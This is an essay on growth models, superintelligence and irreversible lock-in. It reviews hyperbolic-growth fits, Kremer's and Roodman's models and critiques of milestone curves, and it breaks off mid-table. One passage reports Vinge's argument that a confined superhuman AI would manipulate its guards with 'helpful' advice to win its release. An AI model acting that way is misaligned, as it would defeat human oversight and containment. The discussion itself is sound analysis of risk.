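# Accelerating technological change, superintelligence and whether the transition would be irreversible

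## What do acceleration, superintelligence and irreversibility mean here?

Accelerating technological change is the idea that technology advances at a growing pace, so that each generation sees more change than the one before. Many writers add two further claims, that this process will produce superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks, and that superintelligence will then irreversibly fix humanity's future. People often call the three claims together "the singularity". They need different kinds of evidence. Figures on coal, output or computing power help in assessing the pace of change, but are of little help in judging whether a transfer of power to machines would last.

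### Shapes of growth

Acceleration, in the strict sense, is a rise in the growth rate itself, though in ordinary speech the word covers anything that grows fast. An economy that grows by 3% every year adds a larger amount each year, but its growth rate is constant and each doubling takes about 23 years. This is exponential growth, which is steady in the strict sense. In superexponential (or hyperbolic) growth, the rate rises with size, so each doubling takes less time than the last and the curve reaches infinity at a finite date. An S-curve looks exponential at first, then levels off as it nears a ceiling.

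The table shows three invented quantities that all start at 100 and reach 200 in year 20. The quantity in the first column doubles every 20 years forever. In the superexponential column, the growth rate is proportional to size, so it is 2.5% a year at 100, 5% at 200 and 10% at 400. The S-curve has a ceiling of 1,000.

| Year | Constant growth | Superexponential growth | S-curve |
|---|---|---|---|
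| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 10 | 141 | 133 | 143 |
| 20 | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| 30 | 283 | 400 | 273 |
| 35 | 336 | 800 | 315 |
| 40 | 400 | no finite value | 360 |
| 80 | 1,600 | – | 740 |

For the first twenty years the columns stay within a tenth of each other, so someone with patchy historical data could not tell which curve the data followed.

Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, discusses an equation that covers several of these cases. Let knowledge X grow at the rate gX^φ, with g constant. If φ is 1, growth is exponential. If φ is below 1, the percentage growth rate falls as knowledge accumulates. If φ is above 1, knowledge becomes infinite at a finite date (the superexponential column has φ = 2). Some growth theorists rule out this last case because infinite knowledge is impossible. Sandberg thinks this is too hasty, because a curve can describe the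 world well for a long time and then fail when some factor outside the model intervenes. Hardly anyone believes that knowledge would actually become infinite, and growth that depends on physical resources must eventually slow down. Even a civilisation expanding through space at the speed of light gains volume only with the cube of time, which is slower in the long run than any exponential.

### AGI and superintelligence

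Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do all tasks at least as well and as cheaply as a human. This definition follows *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), a study of how long future institutions could last. The cost condition matters because a system that did an accountant's job for fifty times an accountant's salary would not replace accountants.

Superintelligence lies well beyond this. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, requires a system at least as far above the most intelligent human as that human is above a mouse. He does not count speed alone as intelligence. The mathematician and science-fiction author Vernor Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, similarly distinguished "weak superhumanity", a mind like ours running much faster, from "strong superhumanity", a better kind of mind. He doubted that a dog's mind would reach any human insight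 even after a thousand years of thinking. If superintelligence is judged by performance, however, a fast enough human-like mind might well qualify, since doing a job well usually includes doing it in time.

### From Adams to Vinge

*Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) traces the idea of a technological singularity to the American historian Henry Adams, whom most accounts leave out. In *A Law of Acceleration* (1904), Adams used coal to measure progress. By his rough count, the power the world drew from coal doubled every ten years between 1840 and 1900. He checked this rate against ocean steamers. A passenger in 1905 could hire the use of 30,000 horsepower, and halving that figure for every ten years back to 1835 gave 234 horsepower, which he considered accurate enough.

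But doubling every ten years is constant growth of about 7% a year. To show acceleration, Adams needed slower doubling in earlier centuries, for which he had no figures. He suggested a doubling time of 25 or 50 years for the eighteenth century, remarked that in theory one could assume anything for the time being, and tentatively applied one uniform rate back to 1400. He may well have been right that earlier growth was slower, but the acceleration in his law comes from his assumptions about those centuries.

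Five years later Adams tried again with an analogy from physical chemistry, the passage of ice into water and water into steam. His essay "The Rule of Phase Applied to History" (1909), in *The Degradation of the Democratic Dogma*, divides human thought into phases, each lasting the square root of the number of years in the one before. A religious phase of 90,000 years gave way to a mechanical phase of 300, from 1600 to 1900. An electric phase of about seventeen and a half years would follow, then an "ethereal" phase of about four, and thought would reach the limit of its possibilities in 1921. If the mechanical phase ran a century longer, the limit would fall in about 2025. These results depend on the unit of time. Since 300 years is 3,600 months, whose square root is 60 months, the electric phase would have lasted five years if Adams had counted in months. He also allowed for a different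 ending, an indefinitely long stationary period.

The word "singularity" entered this discussion through an obituary of the mathematician John von Neumann. Ulam (1958), in *John von Neumann*, recalled a conversation about the ever faster progress of technology, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race" beyond which human affairs could not continue as people know them. Ulam's account is a one-sentence paraphrase that doesn't mention intelligent machines. In mathematics, an essential singularity is a point near which a function approaches no limit, finite or infinite. If von Neumann meant the term exactly, he had in mind a breakdown of pattern more than a climb to infinity, but a remembered conversation is weak evidence for that reading.

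*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, by the statistician I. J. Good (1966, though later writers usually date it to 1965), opens with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early. Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build one within the twentieth century. He defined it as a machine that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person. Since designing machines is one of those activities, it could design better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. It would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Sandberg and Chalmers both quote this passage but omit the proviso, which is the part most relevant to whether people could change course afterwards.

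Vinge combined these ideas for a NASA-sponsored symposium. He expected greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years and said he would be surprised to see it before 2005 or after 2030. It might come from single computers, large networks, close links between people and machines, or biological improvement of the human mind. He thought von Neumann had meant only normal progress. Vinge expected that progress without superhuman minds would produce only a glut of technical riches that nobody properly absorbed.

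### What "singularity" has meant

Within a few pages, Vinge uses "singularity" to mean a runaway increase in speed, a point beyond which present models of the world fail and nobody can forecast what comes next, and the end of the human era. Sandberg counts nine meanings in the wider literature, including a shift to a new form of social organisation and the midpoint of an S-curve, where growth starts to slow. Chalmers distinguishes a loose sense, ever faster change with unpredictable consequences, from a strict one, in which speed and intelligence go to infinity. He takes Good's intelligence explosion as the core meaning.

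Fast growth and humans losing their place are separate claims, but writers often switch between them and treat evidence for the first as evidence for the second. In a simple model in Sandberg's survey, human ability stays fixed while machine ability rises by the same amount every year, so machines overtake people without any acceleration. The overtaking may still feel abrupt, because people notice differences in ability near their own level much more than differences far below it.

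The confusion persists. In July 2026 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, said that the singularity was under way, but described it as part of one long exponential with no decisive tipping point. A literal exponential has a constant growth rate, not an accelerating one, so a listener needs to know which meaning of "singularity" he intended before agreeing or disagreeing.

### Irreversible in what sense?

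Here, a transition is irreversible if no one could bring back the earlier state of affairs. The word also has a trivial sense that applies to every event, since the past can't be changed.

A change is strictly irreversible if no one could restore the earlier state, whatever they were willing to give up. Burning the only copy of a diary is an example. A change is practically irreversible if someone could restore the earlier state, but no one able to do so will accept what it would take. For example, if a town lets its branch railway close and builders put houses on the trackbed, someone could buy out the owners and relay the track, but no one ever will.

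Lock-in is an event after which far fewer long-run outcomes are likely than before. For example, two parents with different mother tongues might choose one language for their household. Before the choice, their baby could have grown up speaking mainly either language. A few years later, it is almost certain which one it will be, although the family could still switch without much difficulty. Lock-in concerns what is likely to happen, so it can occur even when people are able to change course but almost certainly won't.

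*AGI and Lock-in* defines a feature of the long-run future as locked in at some date if there was notable uncertainty about it before then, and only a much smaller set of possibilities has a non-trivial probability afterwards. The probabilities are those of an imagined observer who has watched millions of civilisations like ours but still cannot foresee the weather or the exact DNA of future people. Human extinction is an obvious case. Another is independent groups sending out space colonies in different directions, after which no one can ever again coordinate them all.

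In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord instead defined lock-in as a state in which key aspects of a civilisation's future are "almost impossible to change". *AGI and Lock-in* rejects this wording because it requires deciding who has which options, which is difficult for artificial minds built to dislike certain changes. If such a mind will never want a change, it is unclear whether that change is possible for it. A definition based on probability avoids this problem, but it does not distinguish a rash decision to make one person's best guess permanent from the settled view of a society that has thought for centuries and remains open to persuasion. Anyone judging whether a lock-in would be a disaster has to consider that difference separately.

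An irreversible change can be gradual. A dominant institution might at first secure only enough stability to last a few decades, then use those decades to extend its expected life to a few hundred years, and so on. Its values could become nearly permanent without a clear point when this happened.

Irreversible changes can also be easy to foresee. For example, the expansion of the Sun will make life on Earth impossible in a few billion years. Once a feature of the future is locked in, a well-informed observer can predict it better than before, so lock-in is in tension with the idea that nobody can forecast the future. Someone who holds that the singularity makes the future unknowable and also settles it permanently needs to explain which features are unknowable and which are settled.

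Whether permanence is bad depends on what becomes permanent. Many people would be glad to secure basic human rights for a very long time, and some stability may be necessary to keep bad values from becoming permanent. A society might also allow change only from sources it endorses, such as democratic votes or moral reflection.

### The steps of the argument

The popular argument runs as follows:

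1. Growth accelerates.
2. Acceleration leads to superintelligence.
3. Superintelligence changes who or what makes the important decisions.
4. No one can undo that change.

Each step can fail independently of the others. Growth may turn out to be constant, or to be on the lower half of an S-curve. Either would weaken forecasts of an early date but would not refute the conclusion, since steady progress can also take machines past the human level.

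Progress may be fast and still never produce superintelligence. Vinge himself described a world in which hardware stops improving because engineers cannot automate the growing complexity of design, nothing ever "wakes up", and people enjoy a golden age that is also the end of progress. Chalmers adds what he calls defeaters: disasters, disinclination or active prevention that keep people from building what they could build. Vinge doubted that prevention would work. He thought the competitive advantage was so large that a ban would only give someone else the lead, and concluded that if the singularity can happen, it will. Fisher and Severini call this the strong version of the case. They contrast it with a weak version, for which they cite the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which a radical transformation is likely if present trends continue and superintelligence is technically feasible. The strong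 version needs a theory of history as well as the evidence about trends that can support the weak one.

A machine could outperform people at every task and still have no authority to make decisions. The engineer Eric Drexler thought that people could confine superhuman systems, physically or by rules, and safely use their results. Vinge replied that a prisoner who thinks a million times faster than the guards would sooner or later offer "helpful" advice that set the prisoner free. Both men were reasoning about machines that did not exist, and Vinge's case rests mostly on analogy.

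Finally, power might pass to machines, or to the few people who direct them, and later pass back. *AGI and Lock-in* argues that AGI would make extremely long-lived institutions feasible, but states explicitly that this does not make them likely. The argument assumes only roughly human-level AI, so a lasting lock-in could happen even if superintelligence is never built.

Suppose, for illustration, that each step has an 80% chance of holding if the earlier steps hold. The chance that all four hold is then about 41%. An irreversible transition could be more likely than that, because it can also happen by routes that skip a step.

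## Has growth accelerated throughout human history?

The popular argument for a singularity begins with the claim that growth accelerates, and its boldest version takes the acceleration back to the Stone Age. Most writers who make that version precise use one equation. Let y be the size of the world's population, or of gross world product (GWP), which is the value of everything the world produces in a year. Then:

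growth rate of y = s × y^B

Here s is a positive constant, and B measures how strongly the growth rate depends on size. This is Sandberg's equation for knowledge with φ equal to 1 + B, so growth is exponential if B is 0. The growth rate doubles every time y doubles if B is 1, and every time y quadruples if B is 0.5.

### Why the curve reaches infinity

The amount added each year is the growth rate times the size, so dy/dt = s × y^(1+B). The trick for solving this is to follow y^(−B), which shrinks as y grows. Its rate of change is −B × y^(−B−1) × dy/dt, and substituting for dy/dt leaves −sB, a constant. So y^(−B) falls in a straight line from its starting value, and a falling straight line reaches zero at a finite date. With y₀ for the starting size and T for that date:

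T = y₀^(−B) / (sB)

y = [sB(T − t)]^(−1/B)

When y^(−B) reaches zero, y becomes infinite. This happens for any B above 0, although a smaller B puts the date further off. The growth rate at any moment is 1 / (B × years left). An economy growing at 2% a year would therefore reach this point in 50 years if B is 1, and in about 91 years if B is 0.55.

Each time y doubles, the time remaining before the infinite date shrinks by a factor of 2^B, so the doubling takes up a fraction 1 − 2^(−B) of that time. The fraction is half when B = 1 and about 32% when B = 0.55. The table starts 100 years before the infinite date.

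| Doubling | Years it takes (B = 1) | Years left (B = 1) | Years it takes (B = 0.55) | Years left (B = 0.55) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 50 | 50 | 32 | 68 |
| 2nd | 25 | 25 | 22 | 47 |
| 3rd | 12.5 | 12.5 | 15 | 32 |
| 4th | 6.3 | 6.3 | 10 | 22 |
| 5th | 3.1 | 3.1 | 6.9 | 15 |
| 10th | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 2.2 |

Infinitely many doublings fit into the century because no finite number of them uses it up. With B = 0.1, each doubling would take only 7% of the remaining time, so someone with noisy data on a few doublings would probably mistake the growth for exponential.

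### Friday, 13 November 2026

Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, fitted this equation to world population. Fruit flies in a milk bottle multiply until crowding stops them, but the three thought that a larger human population might be better at keeping its members alive, because people can communicate and form coalitions against nature.

They collected 24 estimates of world population between the time of Christ and 1958, leaving out any that seemed to copy another. The best fit had B at about 1.01 and missed the estimates by about 7% on average. In that fit, population reached infinity at 2026.87, or Friday, 13 November 2026, give or take five and a half years.

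They estimated that Charlemagne could have used the same method to predict the date to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. They also ran the curve backwards, which gives 200,000 people a million years ago and a single person 200 billion years ago. The first figure is not absurd, but the second falls long before the universe existed.

It is hard to tell how seriously they meant all this. Von Foerster had trained as a magician, the historian MacEachern recounts in *Dr. Doom and the Housewife*, and after defending the article against its critics he never wrote about population again. But the article did make a practical proposal, to cut the birth rate to about half its 1960 level.

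The formula predicted population well for three decades. According to Willms's *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, population was still ahead of the formula in 1994, whereas SciTechDaily's *Scientists Predicted Humanity Would End on November 13, 2026* (2026) has it falling behind from about 1993. The disagreement is small, since the formula gives 5.6 billion for 1994, close to the true number.

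After that the gap widened quickly. The formula gives about 27 billion people for the start of 2020 and about 205 billion for the start of 2026. Popular Science's *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (2026) put the real population at about 8.3 billion a month before the predicted date. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told the magazine that von Foerster "got the picture right just as that picture ceased to be right". The population growth rate had peaked in the 1960s, within a few years of von Foerster's 1960 article.

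A curve that fitted nearly two thousand years of estimates to within 7% was useless for forecasting after about 35 years. Any later fit of the same equation could fail in the same way.

### More people, more inventors

*Population Growth and Technological Change* (Kremer, 1993) describes a mechanism that could explain accelerating growth. Inventing something takes the same effort however many people use it. If each person has the same small chance of a useful idea, a population twice as large has twice as many ideas, and everyone can use all of them.

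In the simplest version of the model, output is A × p^α, where A is the level of technology, p is population and α is a number below 1, because land is fixed and each extra worker adds less output than the last. Output per person is then A × p^(α−1). Following Malthus, Kremer assumes that population rises or falls until output per person is at subsistence level. A 1% improvement in technology therefore raises population by 1/(1−α) per cent, which is 3% when α is two-thirds.

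Kremer then adds that technology grows at the rate g × p, where g is research productivity per person. Combining the two steps gives:

growth rate of population = g × p / (1 − α)

This is the hyperbolic equation with B = 1, which follows from assuming that each invention improves technology by a fixed percentage. If each invention adds a fixed amount instead, the growth rate is proportional to p^α, so B is about two-thirds. Growth still accelerates towards a finite date.

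Kremer's population table, which runs from 125,000 people in 1 million BC to 5.3 billion in 1990, allows a rough check of whether B is 1. If B were exactly 1, the growth rate divided by population would be the same in every period. Annual growth per billion people was 0.33% in the two centuries after year 1, 0.54% in the early eighteenth century and 0.67% in the 1960s, which is fairly steady for a population that grew almost eighteenfold. But the figure is 6.7% for the millennium after 5000 BC and zero for the years from 200 to 400.

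Growth also didn't accelerate continuously. In the same table, population grew by about 0.14% a year between 1000 and 200 BC, but by only about 0.05% a year over the following twelve centuries. That is a long time for noise to last, although a defender of the model can call it noise because the period includes the decline of Rome and several plagues.

Kremer also compared societies that had no technological contact between them, and found that those with larger starting populations later had faster growth in both technology and population. This supports the mechanism without relying on the shape of the world curve, but only a handful of such societies existed, and they differed in many ways besides population size.

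*On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman 2020) reports that Kremer estimated B at 1.22, with a standard error of 0.11, in the regressions on world population up to 1960. Another version gave 1.03.

### Roodman's simulated histories

David Roodman, who did this work at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, thought that Kremer's statistics handled chance badly. A plague or a lucky invention changes the size of the economy, which changes its growth rate, which changes everything afterwards. Kremer's method tacks a random error onto each observation and ignores that knock-on effect. Roodman borrowed mathematics from finance in which shocks arrive continuously and feed into later growth. In rough form:

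growth rate = s × y^B + δ + random shock

The constant δ stands mainly for depreciation, the wearing out of machines and the loss of skills.

Roodman fitted this to GWP from 10,000 BCE to 2019. The series starts at $1.6 billion in 1990 dollars, which is 4 million people times a subsistence income of $400 a year, and ends at $73.6 trillion. From year 1 onwards it relies on the economic historian Angus Maddison's estimates of income per person. To fill the gaps before 1500, he assumed that income per person rose in step with population. For most of its length, the GWP series is therefore based on population estimates and an assumption about income, so its agreement with Kremer's series is not independent evidence.

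His preferred estimate of B is 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. Simulated histories that start from the economy of 2019 reach infinity in 2047 in the median case, with a 95% range of about 16 years either side, and the chance that they never do is about 1 in 10^69. For histories that start in 10,000 BCE, the median date is 1527.

The estimate of B varies with the data used, but is never close to zero. It is 0.43 when the data after 1950 are annual instead of ten-yearly. Extending the data back to a million BCE gives 0.52 or 0.63, depending on whether the post-1950 data are annual or ten-yearly.

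Most of the observations lie between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the simulations, but the model tends to err in the same direction several times in a row. In a plain-language account, *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), Roodman describes refitting the model to the data before each date and comparing its predictions with what came next. World output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile of the predictions from earlier history, and the values for 1870 and 1913 were also above the 90th. Since 1990 the values have all been low. If the model were right, high and low values would be mixed at random. Roodman concludes that nineteenth-century growth probably broke with the past, and that recent growth has been slower and steadier than the model allows.

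World output has recently grown much more slowly than the model implies. Without the model's shocks and depreciation, output would have had to be growing about 6.5% a year in 2019 to reach infinity in 2047 with B = 0.55. It actually doubled between 2000 and 2019, which is about 3.7% a year. At that starting rate, the same B puts infinity about 50 years after 2019, not 28.

Like Sandberg, Roodman takes the infinity as a sign that the model leaves something out. New technology takes time to spread, for instance, so real growth proceeds in steps and would become enormous but not infinite. People also adjust how much they save and invest as conditions change, and production uses up natural resources. When he added this depletion to a related model with several inputs, output soared and then collapsed to nothing.

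He concludes that the long-run human economy is unstable and could go sharply up or sharply down. He adds, correctly, that standard growth models produce steady growth only because economists assume that technology or population grows steadily for reasons outside the model. This is a fair reply to anyone who treats growth of 2% or 3% a year as a law of nature. His claim of instability is less secure. Any model with B above 0 lacks a stable growth rate, so the claim is only as reliable as the estimate of B, which depends on the early data.

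### Hanson's three modes

In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998, revised 2000), the economist Robin Hanson describes the last two million years as three periods of exponential growth, each far faster than the one before.

| Mode | Doubling time | Dominant from | Faster than the previous mode by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC | about 150 times |
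| Farming | 909 years | about 4900 BC | about 250 times |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 | about 140 times |

The process before hunting, in this scheme, is the growth of the largest animal brains, which doubled in size about every 34 million years.

The odd-looking date of 2020 for industry comes from the formula Hanson uses to join the modes, which can make a transition sharp or gradual. Farming replaced hunting sharply because both competed for the same land and labour. Industry and farming helped each other, so in the fitted curve that transition is still going on. The world economy was doubling about every 15 years when Hanson wrote, and the curve had the doubling time falling towards 6.3 years.

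This staircase curve differed from the data by 1.7% on average, while the best-fitting hyperbola differed by 10% and reached infinity in 2004. The comparison makes the staircase look better than it should, because it has eight adjustable parameters and the hyperbola has only three.

To forecast the next mode, Hanson assumed that it would outpace industry by about as much as earlier modes outpaced their predecessors. Dividing industry's doubling time of 6.3 years by the earlier speedups of 250, 150 and 140 gives doubling times of 1.3, 2.1 and 2.3 weeks. A transition would probably come within a century, but its date is much less certain than the new mode's speed. Depending on what one holds constant between modes, the forecast dates include 2067, 2075 and 2120, but also 1976 and 1996, when no such transition happened. In the abstract of his December 2000 version, Hanson says only that the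 pattern "weakly suggests" a new mode.

The evidence is weak because only two of the three speed-ups took place within human history, and the third compares an economy with brain size. The model has also fit this century poorly so far. Growth was supposed to speed up from a doubling time of 15 years, but world output took 19 years to double after 2000.

Even if Hanson is right that past growth came in a series of modes, it could still end in a singularity. Roodman points out that if each mode goes through a similar number of doublings and is over a hundred times faster than the last, an endless series of modes would fit into a finite time. Hanson expects physical limits to stop the series within a few decades of the next transition.

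### How good are the early numbers?

The AI governance researcher Ben Garfinkel doubts that anyone can tell these stories apart. In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), he accepts that growth sped up in the centuries around the Industrial Revolution but sees almost no evidence that this continued an older trend.

Most of the early data are guesses. As far as Garfinkel could establish, Kremer's figures for 10,000 to 400 BC go back to one speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier. Published estimates of world population seldom differ by more than 30%, but this agreement is weak evidence of accuracy, because scholars have copied and adjusted one another's numbers. Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, whose atlas supplies most of the series, implied that they had occasionally made numbers up.

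Population estimates for earlier periods are even less reliable. Hanson's series includes a population of about half a million in 750,000 BC, taken from a 1984 article. Roodman checked the article's calculation and found that multiplying the inhabited area by the population density gives 9.65 million, almost twenty times as many. The article's author readily agreed that there was probably a mistake.

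Errors like these matter because the case for acceleration before 1500 can depend on a single number. Kremer's table gives a world population of 4 million in 10,000 BC, 170 million in year 1 and 425 million in 1500. On these figures, growth was faster after year 1 than before it. But if the population in year 1 was 231 million, the average growth rate was the same in both periods, and a higher number would mean that growth slowed. A database that Roodman uses to weight his observations gives an uncertainty of plus or minus 75% for year 1.

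Garfinkel also ran a regression on population up to 1700. The confidence interval for B was about −0.2 to 0.5, which includes zero, so the data are consistent with plain exponential growth. He puts little weight on this result because the data are so poor.

Roodman replied that Garfinkel had tested the wrong hypothesis. Garfinkel had defined hyperbolic growth as a growth rate proportional to size, which means B = 1. But any B above 0 leads to a singularity, and Roodman's own estimate was only 0.55, so evidence against B = 1 is not evidence against acceleration.

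Roodman is right about the mathematics, and Garfinkel's title refers to a singularity, not to Kremer's exponent. But the reply doesn't make the early data strong evidence of acceleration. An interval from −0.2 to 0.5 is consistent with no acceleration and also with a B only slightly below Roodman's. One estimate uses population and the other uses output, and only Roodman's data include the Industrial Revolution. Much of the evidence for B above 0 probably comes from the last few centuries.

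Researchers use the number of radiocarbon-dated archaeological finds from a region as a rough guide to its past population. In several regions, these records show a distinct surge in population growth, typically around the time intensive farming began, which varied by region. This pattern looks more like a set of local transitions than one smooth worldwide process.

Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who debated the piece with Garfinkel below the post, was not persuaded. He argued that people leave different things behind once they start farming, so the finds may not track population. He also thought that random but continuous growth would produce surges like these. Garfinkel himself thought there was about a one in three chance that the radiocarbon data were useless for settling the question.

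The two also disagreed about which hypothesis was more plausible to begin with. Christiano considered continuous acceleration simpler, because a series of separate exponentials needs extra parameters and still fits the data after 1500 badly. Garfinkel gave more weight to what historians describe. Foragers could hardly accumulate capital, while farming societies got nearly all their energy from plants and animals and had hardly anyone doing organised research. He found it easy to believe that such different economies had different maximum growth rates. Some of the growth after 1500 may also have come from events that could happen only once, such as the arrival of maize and potatoes in the Old World.

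Christiano objected that a long list of causes makes a sudden jump less likely, unless someone can explain why they all changed together. Garfinkel answered that they did change together, within a few centuries, whether or not anyone can explain it. He claimed only that acceleration in steps was about as plausible as smooth acceleration. Roodman agreed that growth may well have accelerated in episodes.

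### Curves through milestones

Some writers measure the gaps between major turning points in history instead of using population and output figures. Roodman traces the method to François Meyer, who in 1947 used four dates: 4500 BCE, 550 BCE, 1100 and 1750. The gaps are about 3,950, 1,650 and 650 years, each roughly 0.4 times the one before. If that ratio continued, infinitely many turning points would occur before about 2183. But replacing 1100 with 1450, for the printing press, changes the gaps to about 3,950, 2,000 and 300 years, which no longer shrink by a constant ratio.

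The inventor Ray Kurzweil made this kind of argument famous. *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001) argues that each stage of evolution or technology provides better tools for making the next, so the pace of progress itself grows exponentially. Its best evidence was that computing speed per dollar doubled every three years in the early twentieth century, every two years in the 1950s and early 1960s, and every year by the end of the century. This is acceleration in the strict sense, but only in one technology. Hanson remarks that some part of the economy is often growing much faster than the whole, and that it almost always slows down once it makes up a large share of the economy.

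Kurzweil's later book *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) plotted milestones from the formation of the Milky Way to the personal computer, with the time since each event on the horizontal axis and the gap before the next event on the vertical axis, both on logarithmic scales. The points fell close to a straight line, but they would also do so if people remembered the recent past in more detail. A list with the same number of events from 10 to 100 years ago, 100 to 1,000 years ago, and so on produces a straight line whatever the true pace of change. The writer Kevin Kelly also pointed out that a chart measured back from the present will show acceleration culminating in the present, no matter when it is drawn.

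In a 2018 re-analysis, the Russian scholar Andrey Korotayev partly answered Kelly's objection by estimating the final date instead of fixing it in advance. He fitted a hyperbola to Kurzweil's milestones and got a singularity in about 2029. A separate list by the physicist Alexander Panov gave about 2027. Korotayev took the agreement as evidence of a real regularity in the history of life and humanity, but two people who draw on the same general histories are likely to choose similar events. Both lists also end around the turn of the century. If they include many recent events merely because those events are recent, the fitted date will fall soon after the list was made, as these dates do. Korotayev interpreted the date as a turning point after which change would gradually slow, not as the start of a technological explosion.

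Theodore Modis, a physicist who makes forecasts with S-curves, had reached a similar view in 2002. He took milestones from thirteen sources and measured the growth of complexity by the spacing between them. An S-curve seemed to fit better than an exponential, and it implied that the rate of change had already peaked. In *The Singularity Myth* (2006), he accused Kurzweil of mistaking the lower half of an S-curve for endless acceleration.

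The warning is reasonable, but Modis's own forecast is no better supported. Before an S-curve bends, it is very hard to tell from the data where it will bend. The 2002 fit also implied that the universe is about halfway through its life. A list of milestones chosen by people cannot show that, so the method is probably finding patterns in the list rather than in the world.

Fisher and Severini argue that the strong case for a singularity needs a theory of history. The same is true of all these curves, including the sceptical ones. Kurzweil treats the evolution of galaxies, animals and computers as a single process. Hanson assumes that the start of farming and the start of industry are similar enough to average. Modis assumes that every growth process eventually fills its niche and levels off, while Garfinkel is inclined to think that foragers, farmers and factory workers lived in economies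 with different rules. A writer has to choose among these views before drawing a curve, because the choice determines which observations belong on the same graph.

### Which accelerations are secure?

Researchers broadly agree that growth rose after 1700. In Kremer's table, population growth increases from 0.33% a year in the early eighteenth century to 2% in the 1960s. Output per person also rose over this period.

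Modern population growth is also many times faster than the average for the farming era, even allowing for the poor data. Growth from 4 million people in 10,000 BC to 610 million in 1700 averages 0.043% a year, a doubling about every 1,600 years. If the first figure is wrong by a factor of four in either direction, the average is still between 0.03% and 0.06%.

Foragers must have multiplied even more slowly than farmers. If their population had grown to 4 million at the farming-era rate, it would have been a single couple about 34,000 years earlier, when people already lived on several continents.

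Average growth rose from foraging to farming and again from farming to industry. Whether it rose during the farming era is unknown, because the answer depends on numbers like the one for year 1. Since the 1960s, population growth has not kept accelerating, and world output has fallen well short of Roodman's curve. The claim that growth has accelerated throughout human history is therefore too strong, though growth is far faster now than it was for most of that time.

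The dates that come out of the equation are much less reliable than their error bars suggest.

| Who fitted it | Data | Date of infinity |
|---|---|---|
| Hanson | World product from 2 million BC | 2004 |
| Von Foerster and colleagues | Population from year 1 to 1958 | 2026 |
| Roodman (preferred) | GWP from 10,000 BCE | 2047 |
| Roodman | GWP from 1 million BCE, annual after 1950 | 2060 |
| Roodman | Population from 10,000 BCE | 2175 |

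Two of these dates have passed. The dates differ by far more than the margin of 16 years either side in Roodman's preferred fit, because that margin covers chance and measurement within one model, not the choice of model or data.

The long-run record is a reason to doubt that growth of 2% or 3% a year is normal and permanent. Growth has been that fast for only a small part of history, and average growth has risen enormously at least twice. Christiano summarized what the record implies about another acceleration as "maybe, maybe not", which is vague but differs from a confident forecast that the future will resemble the recent past.

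In Kremer's model, better technology feeds more people, and more people invent better technology. Richer families now have fewer children, so extra output no longer leads to more inventors as it once did. A curve fitted to those earlier centuries cannot show whether this process is still running, or whether something else will take the place of the extra inventors.

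## Why did growth stop accelerating, and could AI start it again?

In Kremer's loop, more people produced more ideas, more ideas raised output, and higher output supported more people. Davidson's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021) dates the end of this loop to about 1880. World population growth kept rising until the 1960s, but the loop ended earlier because rich countries did most of the research and their birth rates fell first.

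More people still produce more ideas, and more ideas still raise output, but higher output now raises income per person instead of population.

Income per person has grown very steadily in the United States, which economists often use to represent the technological frontier. Roodman gives an average of 1.7% a year since 1820, a rate that doubles income every 41 years and raises it about 29-fold in two centuries. *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), Conversable Economist's summary of an essay by the Stanford economist Charles Jones, gives an average of about 2% since 1870. Together these averages imply growth of around 1% a year between 1820 and 1870. US growth therefore accelerated in the nineteenth century, but then stayed near 2% through electrification, antibiotics, computers and the internet.

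Economic growth stayed surprisingly steady even though US population growth fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s. If a fixed fraction of people had new ideas, progress should have slowed. The usual explanation is that the number of researchers grew much faster than the population.

### Why steady growth needs more and more researchers

Economists describe this with an idea-production equation. Let A be the level of technology, usually measured as total factor productivity (TFP), which is output per unit of labour and capital combined. Let S be the number of researchers. Then:

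growth rate of A = α × S × A^(−β)

Here α is a positive constant, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0, a constant number of researchers keeps technology growing at a constant rate. If β is above 0, each researcher improves technology by a smaller percentage as it advances.

For growth to stay constant when β is above 0, S × A^(−β) must stay constant, so S must rise as fast as A^β. If technology grows at the rate g_A, then A^β grows at β × g_A. Writing g_S for the growth rate of the number of researchers, this gives:

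g_A = g_S / β

Long-run growth therefore depends on how fast the number of researchers grows, not on how many there are. Suppose β is 3 and a country doubles its research workforce once, then lets it grow at the same rate as before. Technology at first advances twice as fast. But the easier ideas run out sooner, growth falls back to its old rate, and technology ends up only about 26% ahead of where it would have been (2^(1/3) ≈ 1.26).

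### Falling research productivity

Many growth models assume that β is 0. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, tested this by dividing the growth rate of technology by the number of researchers. They call the result research productivity, and it would stay constant over time if β were 0. To count researchers, they divided research spending by the earnings of highly educated workers, which gives the number of such workers the money could hire.

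Across the whole US economy, research effort rose 23-fold between the 1930s and the 2000s, while research productivity fell by a factor of 41. Productivity halved about every 13 years, so the country had to double its research effort that often to keep growing at the same rate.

The national figures could be misleading, because research might be spreading over more and more products while remaining as productive as ever within each one. So Bloom and colleagues repeated the calculation for particular technologies and for firms. The ranges in the table come from measuring research effort in two ways.

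| Area | Period | Annual change in research productivity | β |
|---|---|---|---|
| US economy | 1930–2015 | −5.3% | 3.4 |
| Computer chips | 1971–2014 | −6.8% | 0.2 |
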